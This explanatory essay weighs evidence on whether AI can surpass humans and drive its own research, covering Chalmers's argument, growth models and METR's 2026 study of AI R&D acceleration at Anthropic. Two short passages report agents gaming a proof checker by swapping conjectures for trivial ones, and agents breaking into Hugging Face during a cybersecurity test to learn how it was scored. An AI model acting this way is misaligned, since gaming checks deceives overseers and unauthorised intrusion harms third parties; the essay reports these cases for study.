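The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the most careful version of the argument that machines will go far beyond people. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse. His argument has three premises:

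1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create more intelligent ones, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. He thought the most likely reason for the process to stop was a lack of will or deliberate prevention.

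For the first premise, he argued that the brain is a machine and that people should eventually be able to emulate it. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster.

The second premise depends on AI coming from what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't extendible, and neither is brain emulation, since copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning is a better candidate because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. They have already done both many times, which makes this premise look stronger now than in 2010.

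The third premise, which Chalmers called the "most crucial assumption" in the argument, is that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Both this premise and Good's argument fail if each gain is much smaller than the last. The example of the company with 10,000 copies doesn't depend on this premise, because the company gets its superhuman organisation by buying computers.

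### Learning more than the teachers know

However powerful its hardware, a system needs something to learn from. A language model trained to predict human writing is rewarded for reproducing what people would write, including their mistakes. Its ability might therefore level off near that of the people who wrote its training data.

This limit isn't strict. In 2023 Yudkowsky pointed out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. An author can easily multiply two large primes and print the product followed by the primes, but a model has to factorise the product to predict the primes. A model can also combine many people's strengths. Edwin Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that a network trained only on chess games by players rated up to 1,000 could play at about 1,500, because the players' individual mistakes partly cancelled out. A network trained on games by players rated up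 to 1,500 didn't surpass them in this way.

In 2017, DeepMind trained one network to copy the moves of strong human Go players and another, AlphaGo Zero, only on games against itself. The first network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

In self-play, the network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the game's final result. The next search starts from a better network and finds even better moves.

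AlphaZero, which used the same method, overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games and lost 6. The rules of chess determine who has won, so nobody has to understand the moves, and the opponent is always exactly as strong as the learner. Nothing in this process refers to human ability, and progress continued past human level.

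Programs that check answers give language models the kind of feedback that the rules of the game gave AlphaZero. Suppose a model solves a problem once in every 1,000 attempts. In 1,000 attempts it has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and in 5,000 more than 99 per cent. Training on the successes makes further successes more likely and helps the model solve harder problems. A developer can also let a model reason at length and then train its successor to reach the same answer more directly, much as AlphaZero's network learned from its search. Training on successes fails when the model never succeeds, because there is nothing to reinforce.

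### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is the best place to look for superhuman results from language models, because problems that generations of experts failed to solve are easy to identify. Genewein and colleagues list several AI results from 2026.

| Result | Who announced it | Who or what has checked it |
|---|---|---|
| The Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid | OpenAI | The list cites only OpenAI's own paper |
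| Hundreds of manuscripts on many problems | OpenAI | Lean, a proof-checking program, for many of them |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how hard certain logic problems are, is false | Anthropic and OpenAI | Nobody named; the list calls these "candidate refutations" |
| The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones, is true | Turturean | Lean |

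Lean checks whether every step of a proof follows from the ones before. Passing this check is stronger evidence than a referee's opinion, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture. The list names no outside mathematician who has confirmed any of these results. OpenAI warned that the manuscripts without a Lean proof could contain errors, as TNW reported in October 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude announced in November needs the same scrutiny. Because a mathematician steered the work, it also doesn't show what the model could have done alone.

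Even if only the Lean-checked results hold up, AI has answered research questions that specialists had left open. AI is therefore already beyond ordinary human level in part of mathematics, though still far from outperforming whole research fields at everything.

People had posed nearly all these problems, using concepts that people had invented. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suspects that AI trained on human writing may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts, a limit he calls the abstraction barrier. A model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity, however many texts it had. In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI given what Einstein knew in the early 1900s could discover the theory. He said that no system could do it at the time.

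AlphaZero found strong strategies without studying human games, but always within fixed rules. There is little evidence yet on whether AI can invent a new science. If it can't, a company could still run millions of human-level copies, so this limit would be more of an obstacle to quality superintelligence than to speed or collective superintelligence.

### Where answers are hard to check

Training AI beyond human level requires a reliable way to judge answers that are better than any person could produce. Genewein and colleagues call the lack of such a method for general intelligence the evaluation problem. It is most serious for work such as business strategy, where feedback is slow and a company never learns what another strategy would have achieved. Progress in such work may lag well behind progress in mathematics.

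Human judges could be used instead, but they can reward answers that merely sound right. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued with thousands of volunteers about public policy. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether the volunteer thought the other side had made things up. Training a model to win such people's approval would therefore do little to reward accuracy.

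Automatic judges have weaknesses too. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference where AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and others soon copied it. Some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott, but had no power to stop it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to find out how the test was scored.

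One way to evaluate superhuman AI systems is to have them compete against each other, as in chess, or set each other problems. Another is to judge them by real scientific progress, which is hard to fake but gives slow and infrequent feedback. AI can also help people check its work. None of these methods yet gives a general measure of superhuman ability, so the evaluation problem is a good reason to expect uneven progress. It is a weaker reason to expect progress to stop, because AI can keep improving in fields where work is easy to check, including much of programming.

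### Slow experiments and hard problems

As Muehlhauser objected to Urban, faster thinking doesn't speed up experiments. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much this matters. If a share s of a project can't go any faster, and the rest goes k times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

| Share that can't go faster | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if the rest is 1,000 times as fast |
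|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |

When experiments take up half the time, even an extremely fast AI can only double the pace of research. Better researchers can reduce that share by choosing more informative experiments, running many at once, or replacing some with simulations. If only 10 per cent of the work stayed at its old speed, a ten-year project could finish in about a year. Physical experiments therefore limit how fast many sciences can progress, but they don't keep AI at human level.

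Some problems are hard for any computer. If solving a puzzle with n pieces takes 2^n steps, a machine a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more pieces in the same time. Disproving the Exponential Time Hypothesis would mean that some of these problems are easier than most computer scientists believed, but not that they are easy.

However, an imperfect answer is usually good enough. No computer could search every possible game of chess, yet programs play far better than any human by searching a tiny, well-chosen part of them. Genewein and colleagues point out that theory rarely shows in advance how good such shortcuts can be, so we can learn little from proofs that a problem is hard about what a superintelligence could do in practice.

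Prediction is also limited because small measurement errors can grow. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements 1,000 times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and by less in practice because the smallest errors grow fastest. On a task like this, a far more intelligent system might do only slightly better than a good human team.

### Can AI leave people far behind?

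Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, think many important tasks are like this. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They reject superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized", because they don't think intelligence is a single scale on which AI can leave humans far behind. People are unusually good at using tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor think AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them.

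The conclusion that AI could far exceed people doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers restated his argument using only one ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it. Muehlhauser (2012) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system achieves its goals across many fields, which avoids using humans as the yardstick. Under either approach, AI could be far ahead of people in science but only slightly ahead in weather forecasting.

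Comparing AI with people who use AI also makes it almost impossible for AI to win, because a person could pass on the AI's answer. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by giving their imaginary experts only the technology of 2010. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is still useful for judging who will have power, since any AI would have to compete with people who have AI tools. But it is little help in judging whether AI's own ability has a limit.

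In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make the testable predictions that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They expect human performance on these tasks to be close to the best possible. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, says these predictions are already false or soon will be.

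The 2026 evidence on persuasion goes largely against them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, ordinary people moved volunteers' opinions by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale, and elite debaters moved them by 8.3. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points, a wider gap than the one between debaters and ordinary people. The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's.

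The researchers also asked an AI and professional fundraisers to persuade people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7.

The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message, with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. This is a small case of speed superintelligence, and the advantage is real because nobody has to slow the AI down outside an experiment.

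However, when the researchers contacted the volunteers again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The conversations were also in writing, which suits AI, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice. The results show that AI can clearly outperform experts at persuasion, but the researchers didn't test whether it can talk people into seriously harming their own interests.

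The evidence on forecasting is much weaker. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports private claims that AI systems make large profits on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. One person claimed to have beaten the stock market by 25 per cent and two prediction markets by similar margins. The author believes these accounts, but people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about their results.

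A small advantage in accuracy can also produce large profits. Someone who wins 55 per cent of bets at even odds makes an average profit of 10 per cent of the stake per bet, and can bet many times.

The usual test of a forecast, the Brier score, shows how little room there can be for improvement. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. If an event's true probability is p and the forecast is f, then

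expected score = p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

If a candidate really has a 70 per cent chance of winning an election, a forecaster who says 60 per cent can expect a Brier score of 0.22, and one who says 70 per cent can expect 0.21 (lower is better). Nobody can reduce that 0.21 without better information about the election. An AI that reads far more polls and local news than any person might get some of that information, and could then make a more accurate forecast than 70 per cent. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of small margins could prove right for elections, even if AI forecasters are already making money.

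## Would AI that does AI research speed growth up or only offset diminishing returns?

A small advantage over people matters more in AI research than in election forecasting, because an AI that does better research helps build its successor. But each improvement uses up an idea, and the next idea may take more work to find. The feedback version of the argument depends on which effect is stronger.

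### A model with one equation

Economists often describe innovation with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues build on it. For AI software it is

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the efficiency of the software, or how much ability a developer gets from a fixed set of chips. R is the research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the speedup is smaller because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

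While people do the research, a company can keep growth steady only by adding more of them. If AI does it, better software supplies the extra researchers. A company whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates along a hyperbolic curve when λ is larger than β, stays exponential when the two are equal, and slows down when β is larger. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so growth accelerates when r is above 1.

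The table sets λ to 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| | β = 0.5 (r = 2) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.5 (r = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| First ten together | 3.3 years | 10 years | 75 years |

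In the first column, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so even infinitely many doublings would take only about 3.4 times as long as the first, or about 41 months. In the last column, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research there too, a possibility that Good's argument for an explosion doesn't account for.

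### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

The best-known evidence on β comes from Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that it took about 18 times as much research effort to keep Moore's law going in 2014 as in 1971. That is a little over four doublings of effort, and over the same period the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Output therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5. In this model, that result supports an intelligence explosion, although sceptics often cite the 18-fold rise as evidence against one.

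For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his colleagues found a β of about 3, which makes r only about a third if λ is 1. Ideas got harder to find both in chips and in the wider economy, and with a constant number of researchers growth would have slowed in both. But if chips had been able to do chip research, their progress would have accelerated. Whether AI that does AI research would speed growth up therefore depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find in AI software, which neither figure measures.

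Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that r was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence on software and concluded that r for AI could well be above 1. Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about six years with an r of 1.2 and about 25 years with an r of 0.8. The available data are not enough to reliably distinguish these two values. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year, and that range alone changes the estimate of r by a factor of two for the same growth in research effort.

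Research effort is also hard to measure, because AI companies publish little about how many people work on algorithms or how much computing power their experiments use. Past returns may be a poor guide to future returns, because researchers could exhaust one family of methods or discover a more productive one.

### A loop that is only partly closed

An r above 1 produces accelerating growth only if AI does the research, or nearly all of it. While people still do much of the work, doubling the software's efficiency less than doubles research effort. Let c be the percentage by which effort rises when A rises by 1 per cent. Growth then accelerates without help from outside if

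r × c > 1

With full automation, c is 1. If r is 1.2, the loop can sustain itself only when c is at least 0.83, so AI could already help researchers greatly without reaching that point.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close the loop is to that point. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They calculate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Their rough estimate is that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since companies launched coding agents, programs that write and test code on their own.

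At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, a gain in research productivity of 9 per cent per point compounds to a 3.3-fold gain each year, and 15 per cent per point to a sevenfold gain. On this estimate the loop is therefore well short of the threshold, although Cunningham and colleagues see evidence that it is getting stronger and don't rule out that it could reach the threshold soon. The 9 per cent figure comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which are weak evidence for such an important number.

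Naam was more sceptical. In September 2026, the same month Cunningham and colleagues published their paper, he estimated that the feedback would have to become 5 to 10 times as strong to produce an intelligence explosion. The increase in their paper, from 9 per cent to 15, is only about 1.7-fold. The two estimates are far apart, even allowing for different methods.

Acceleration could also be self-sustaining for some abilities but not for others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as making a training program run faster, from "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might improve rapidly at narrow capabilities but barely at broad ones. It might even improve at only one kind of algorithmic research, in which case the other kinds would slow the whole process. Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last, because β and λ can change as the software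 improves.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a company's AI did ten times as much thinking but had only the same chips for experiments, progress might not be ten times as fast.

A formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, adopts, takes a middle position:

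software progress = labour^0.55 × compute for experiments^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and AI. With compute fixed, adding labour always speeds up progress, but with diminishing returns. Ten times as much labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about 13 times as fast.

Under the same formula, the same data can put r above or below 1, depending on what counts as research effort. Suppose a company doubles its research staff and quadruples its compute for experiments every year, while its software triples in efficiency, which is 1.6 doublings. If the analyst counts only staff, effort doubles once a year and r is 1.6. If the analyst counts both inputs with Greenblatt's weights, effort doubles 1.45 times a year and r is 1.1. But an explosion driven by software alone would have to happen with a nearly fixed stock of chips, where only the labour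 part of effort can grow, and that lowers the relevant figure to about 0.6.

There is little direct evidence on the bottleneck. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, collected data on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their first model, labour could easily replace compute. When they accounted for useful experiments getting bigger as the leading models do, they found that labour and compute were complements, meaning that a shortage of one limits the value of the other. Data from four companies over ten years are not enough to show which model is right.

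Those who expect the bottleneck to be mild can reply that better researchers need fewer experiments, and that efficient software reduces the computation each experiment needs, since a model of a given ability takes less to train. But that reduction helps less if important results appear only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' work on transformers suggests they sometimes do.

Compute for experiments is one of several possible bottlenecks. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a company has to divide its hardware between running them and running their experiments. People may still be needed to choose which problems to work on, and if AI can't learn to do this, each additional AI researcher will add less. Shortages of data and training compute could mean that better algorithms improve models less. Higher AI revenue could pay for more of all these things, but that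 would bring back the investment limits that the feedback version was meant to avoid.

### The philosophers' version of the dispute

Chalmers's argument depends on the assumption that the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion to intelligence, which he called the proportionality thesis. In support, he argued that Alan Turing and an ordinary person differ fairly modestly in general ability but enormously in the machines they could design.

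In the growth model, the thesis means that research effort rises in proportion to A. It does not specify β, so it could be true even if each generation of AI took longer to produce than the last. For example, a designer who is 10 per cent better finishes no sooner if the next design is 10 per cent harder.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis needs strong evidence because it predicts growth that accelerates until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He expects several obstacles to slow that growth. Good ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and his colleagues showed. One component that improves slowly can hold back a system whose other parts improve quickly. Hardware runs into physical limits, and in fields such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains. Thorstad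 also objects that comparing two people covers only a short stretch of the scale, while the hypothesis needs the relation between intelligence and the ability to design intelligent machines to hold through many rounds of improvement.

He is right about the burden of proof, and Turing's example doesn't meet it. But his evidence that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. Moore's law shows that ideas can get much harder to find even in a field where r is well above 1. The chess evidence has the same problem with units as every measure of ability, and the AI research loop depends on research getting faster, regardless of how that affects a score.

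Yudkowsky had answered the argument from diminishing returns in 2013, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He thought the history of science was a misleading guide because it shows the effect of adding more scientists with the same kind of brain, not of improving the brain itself. He looked instead at human evolution. Our ancestors' brains started at about the size of a chimpanzee's and more than tripled in a few million years, with no sign that each step required exponentially more natural selection. He argued that the process should have slowed drastically if each gain in intelligence were much harder than the last.

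This is a reasonable argument against very steep diminishing returns in the range between chimpanzees and people. It is less useful for estimating r, because skulls show how big brains were but not how well they worked, and natural selection doesn't search for improvements the way researchers do. Yudkowsky considered the size of the returns an open question and wanted economists to build formal models of it. Economists have since built such models, which show which numbers matter, but those numbers have to come from AI companies.

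### What the companies have reported

Most of those numbers come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but that its AI cannot yet design its successor alone. It also reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February.

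Neither figure measures how much faster research goes. If Claude writes 80 per cent of the code but people spend most of their time deciding what to test and waiting for results, the gain could be small. The second figure, the share of work Claude leads, also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but it rose very quickly. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead most of the work by mid-2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

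Anthropic had relied on staff surveys to argue that the risk from automated research was low. In May 2026 METR (2026) rejected that argument as inadequate, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and people's difficulty judging how much AI speeds them up. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially well before automating all of it. Anthropic then let METR investigate the risk directly.

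### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed outside study of the feedback loop at a leading AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

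The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted the AECI scores of Anthropic's models over time and found that they had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The plot includes models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR dated each by the day it became available to most of Anthropic's staff. That date makes sense for studying a feedback loop because a model can start helping with research then, even if the company never sells it.

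METR combined the scores with evidence it couldn't publish, and most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The result conflicts somewhat with what Anthropic had told the public. Its August risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In September,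 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical document that accompanies a model) had given a speed-up of at least 1.5. That is compatible with METR's figure, but readers could easily take it to mean a much smaller speed-up.

The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. If the threshold is met, the company must strengthen security and monitor more closely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models that existed in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

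### How solid is the factor of two?

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to build the index. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The first explanation would weaken the finding considerably.

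The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Mythos was a new and more capable family of models, and a single large jump can make a straight line through the points look steeper. In the forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a separate slope afterwards. This version also fits the data well, and its slope after the jump is 1.63 times the slope before it. METR argues that a jump alone doesn't explain the steeper trend, because the newest internal models continue to climb.

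| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Without the newest internal models (Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card) | 1.7 |
| Jump at Mythos, then a new slope (dprkay) | 1.63 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

Every row is above 1, so some acceleration is likely on this index. A doubling is a reasonable central estimate, but the scores alone don't rule out a much smaller increase.

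Epoch AI's own index of public frontier models follows a straight line, with no second acceleration in late 2025. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that the indexes differ because Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's. Todd considers coding more relevant to a feedback loop. That is sensible, but if the guess is right, the acceleration is partly narrow in Cunningham and colleagues' sense. Epoch's index also omits the unreleased models that made Anthropic's line steeper.

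METR says it might have overestimated the speedup because AECI consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later rate look fast. It also says it might have underestimated the speedup, because some growth rates had risen again just before the study ended and the index has sometimes understated gains in practical usefulness.

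Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR submitted about 100 pages and could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but not what had been redacted. It also had no access to the unreleased models, and had not asked for it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean that the strongest evidence readers have about the loop is the judgement of a few people who disagreed about how to interpret the material.

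### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which removes the most obvious alternative explanation, but it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. It is very uncertain about this figure, and most of its reasoning is redacted. Anthropic's own staff had not reached a consensus.

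One staff researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal emoji polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. A person who writes a program 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for the experiment to finish.

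A figure that high is roughly what the growth model requires. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but had no part in the study and didn't see the redacted evidence, works backwards from the factor of two in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Only the algorithmic part of effective compute sped up. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency tenfold, effective compute doubles 5.3 times a year, with 2 doublings from compute and 3.3 from algorithms. Twice that pace is 10.6 doublings a year. With the same growth in compute, algorithms must contribute 8.6 of them, which is 2.6 times as many as before.

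Cotra allows for a speed-up of 2 to 3 times at this step. She assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour if compute stays on its old path. That speed-up therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Because faster research exhausts the easy ideas sooner, she raises her guess for October 2026 to about 10 times. She compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is a much bigger change than having ten assistants.

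The match with the polls is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused all or nearly all of the factor of two. The calculation shows how large a gain in labour that would require, and someone who finds a tenfold gain hard to believe could take it as a reason to doubt METR's figure.

Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, so part of the acceleration should be attributed to that compute. In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and compute both grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55 per cent of the gain, counted in doublings. Fifty-five per cent of METR's 80 is 44, close to Tadepalli's conclusion that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Labour would also have to grow only two- to threefold to speed up algorithmic progress by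 that much.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this, since a company can run more experiments without growing its final training runs any faster. But Tadepalli infers the extra compute largely from the incentive to buy it. If he is right, the feedback is real but depends on a growing supply of chips, so it resembles the trend version more than a loop that could run on software alone.

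### One speed-up or a series of them?

A factor of two, even if AI caused all of it, doesn't show that r is above 1. A single large increase in research effort also accelerates growth, but the effect fades as researchers use up the ideas within reach. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, software efficiency has been tripling every year, and AI suddenly multiplies research labour by ten. Growth at first becomes 3.2 times as fast. If labour then grows only at its old rate, growth in efficiency slows to about 1.7 times its old rate after one year and 1.3 times after two. An observer with only the first year of data would see a large acceleration and might easily extrapolate it to an explosion.

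METR's evidence covers almost exactly one year, but some signs suggest that the increase is not a single step. In October, staff reported double the productivity they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, and METR judged that AI's share of the acceleration had grown over time. It also saw no strong diminishing returns, and no shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas that would stop progress in the following twelve months. METR is not confident about these bottlenecks, because its view of them changed several times as it received more information.

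METR had expected marked acceleration to be difficult, because overcoming diminishing returns would take a remarkable increase in some other input. If METR's figure is about right, AI has supplied much of that input, and better models speed up research a lot. Cotra notes that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Anthropic was also adding staff and computers during this period, so the acceleration doesn't meet Cunningham and colleagues' definition of self-sustaining, which holds those inputs fixed.

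Anthropic's researchers were also still using AI mainly as an assistant. METR saw early signs of more autonomous work, which would raise c, the share of each software gain that feeds back into research. If r were above 1, the pace would keep rising after growth in staff and chips had slowed. No company has yet published data from such a slowdown. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed, including where it stands against its threshold, in the weeks after METR's report.

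## How far can a past trend be trusted as a forecast?

METR measured one year of faster progress at Anthropic, which is very little data for a forecast. But even a much longer record can hide an approaching limit. On a logistic curve, growth slows only gradually as the quantity nears its ceiling:

growth rate = initial rate × (1 − level ÷ ceiling)

| Level, as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate, as a share of the initial rate | Doublings left below the ceiling |
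|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 90% | 3.3 |
| 25% | 75% | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |

A quantity on a logistic curve that has reached 10 per cent of its ceiling can double only a little more than three times, yet it still grows at 90 per cent of its initial rate. If it used to double every 7 months, it now doubles every 7.8. Nobody could detect such a small change in METR's time horizons, because the range for a single model ran from 5 to 66 hours.

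Noisy data are equally weak evidence that a ceiling exists. An S-curve can fit early data almost equally well whether its ceiling is just above the last point or a thousand times higher. A good fit to an exponential curve, or to a logistic curve such as Modis's, is therefore weak evidence about whether growth will continue.

Knowing what causes a trend helps in forecasting it more than extra data points do. The clock speed of computer processors rose several thousandfold between the early 1970s and 2003, to about 3 billion cycles a second. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop chips had reached about 6 billion. Engineers had kept heat under control by lowering the voltage whenever they shrank the transistors, until lowering it further would have let too much current leak through. Thirty years of speed data gave little sign of the slowdown, but an engineer who knew about the voltage could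 see it coming. In AI, spending provides more than a third of the growth in effective compute, and it can't outgrow the world economy, however steadily it has risen so far.

### What happened to other technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy and three colleagues tested how well trends predict the cost of technology. They collected data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy technologies and computer hardware. For different points in the past, they fitted six formulas to the data available by then and compared the forecasts with what happened later.

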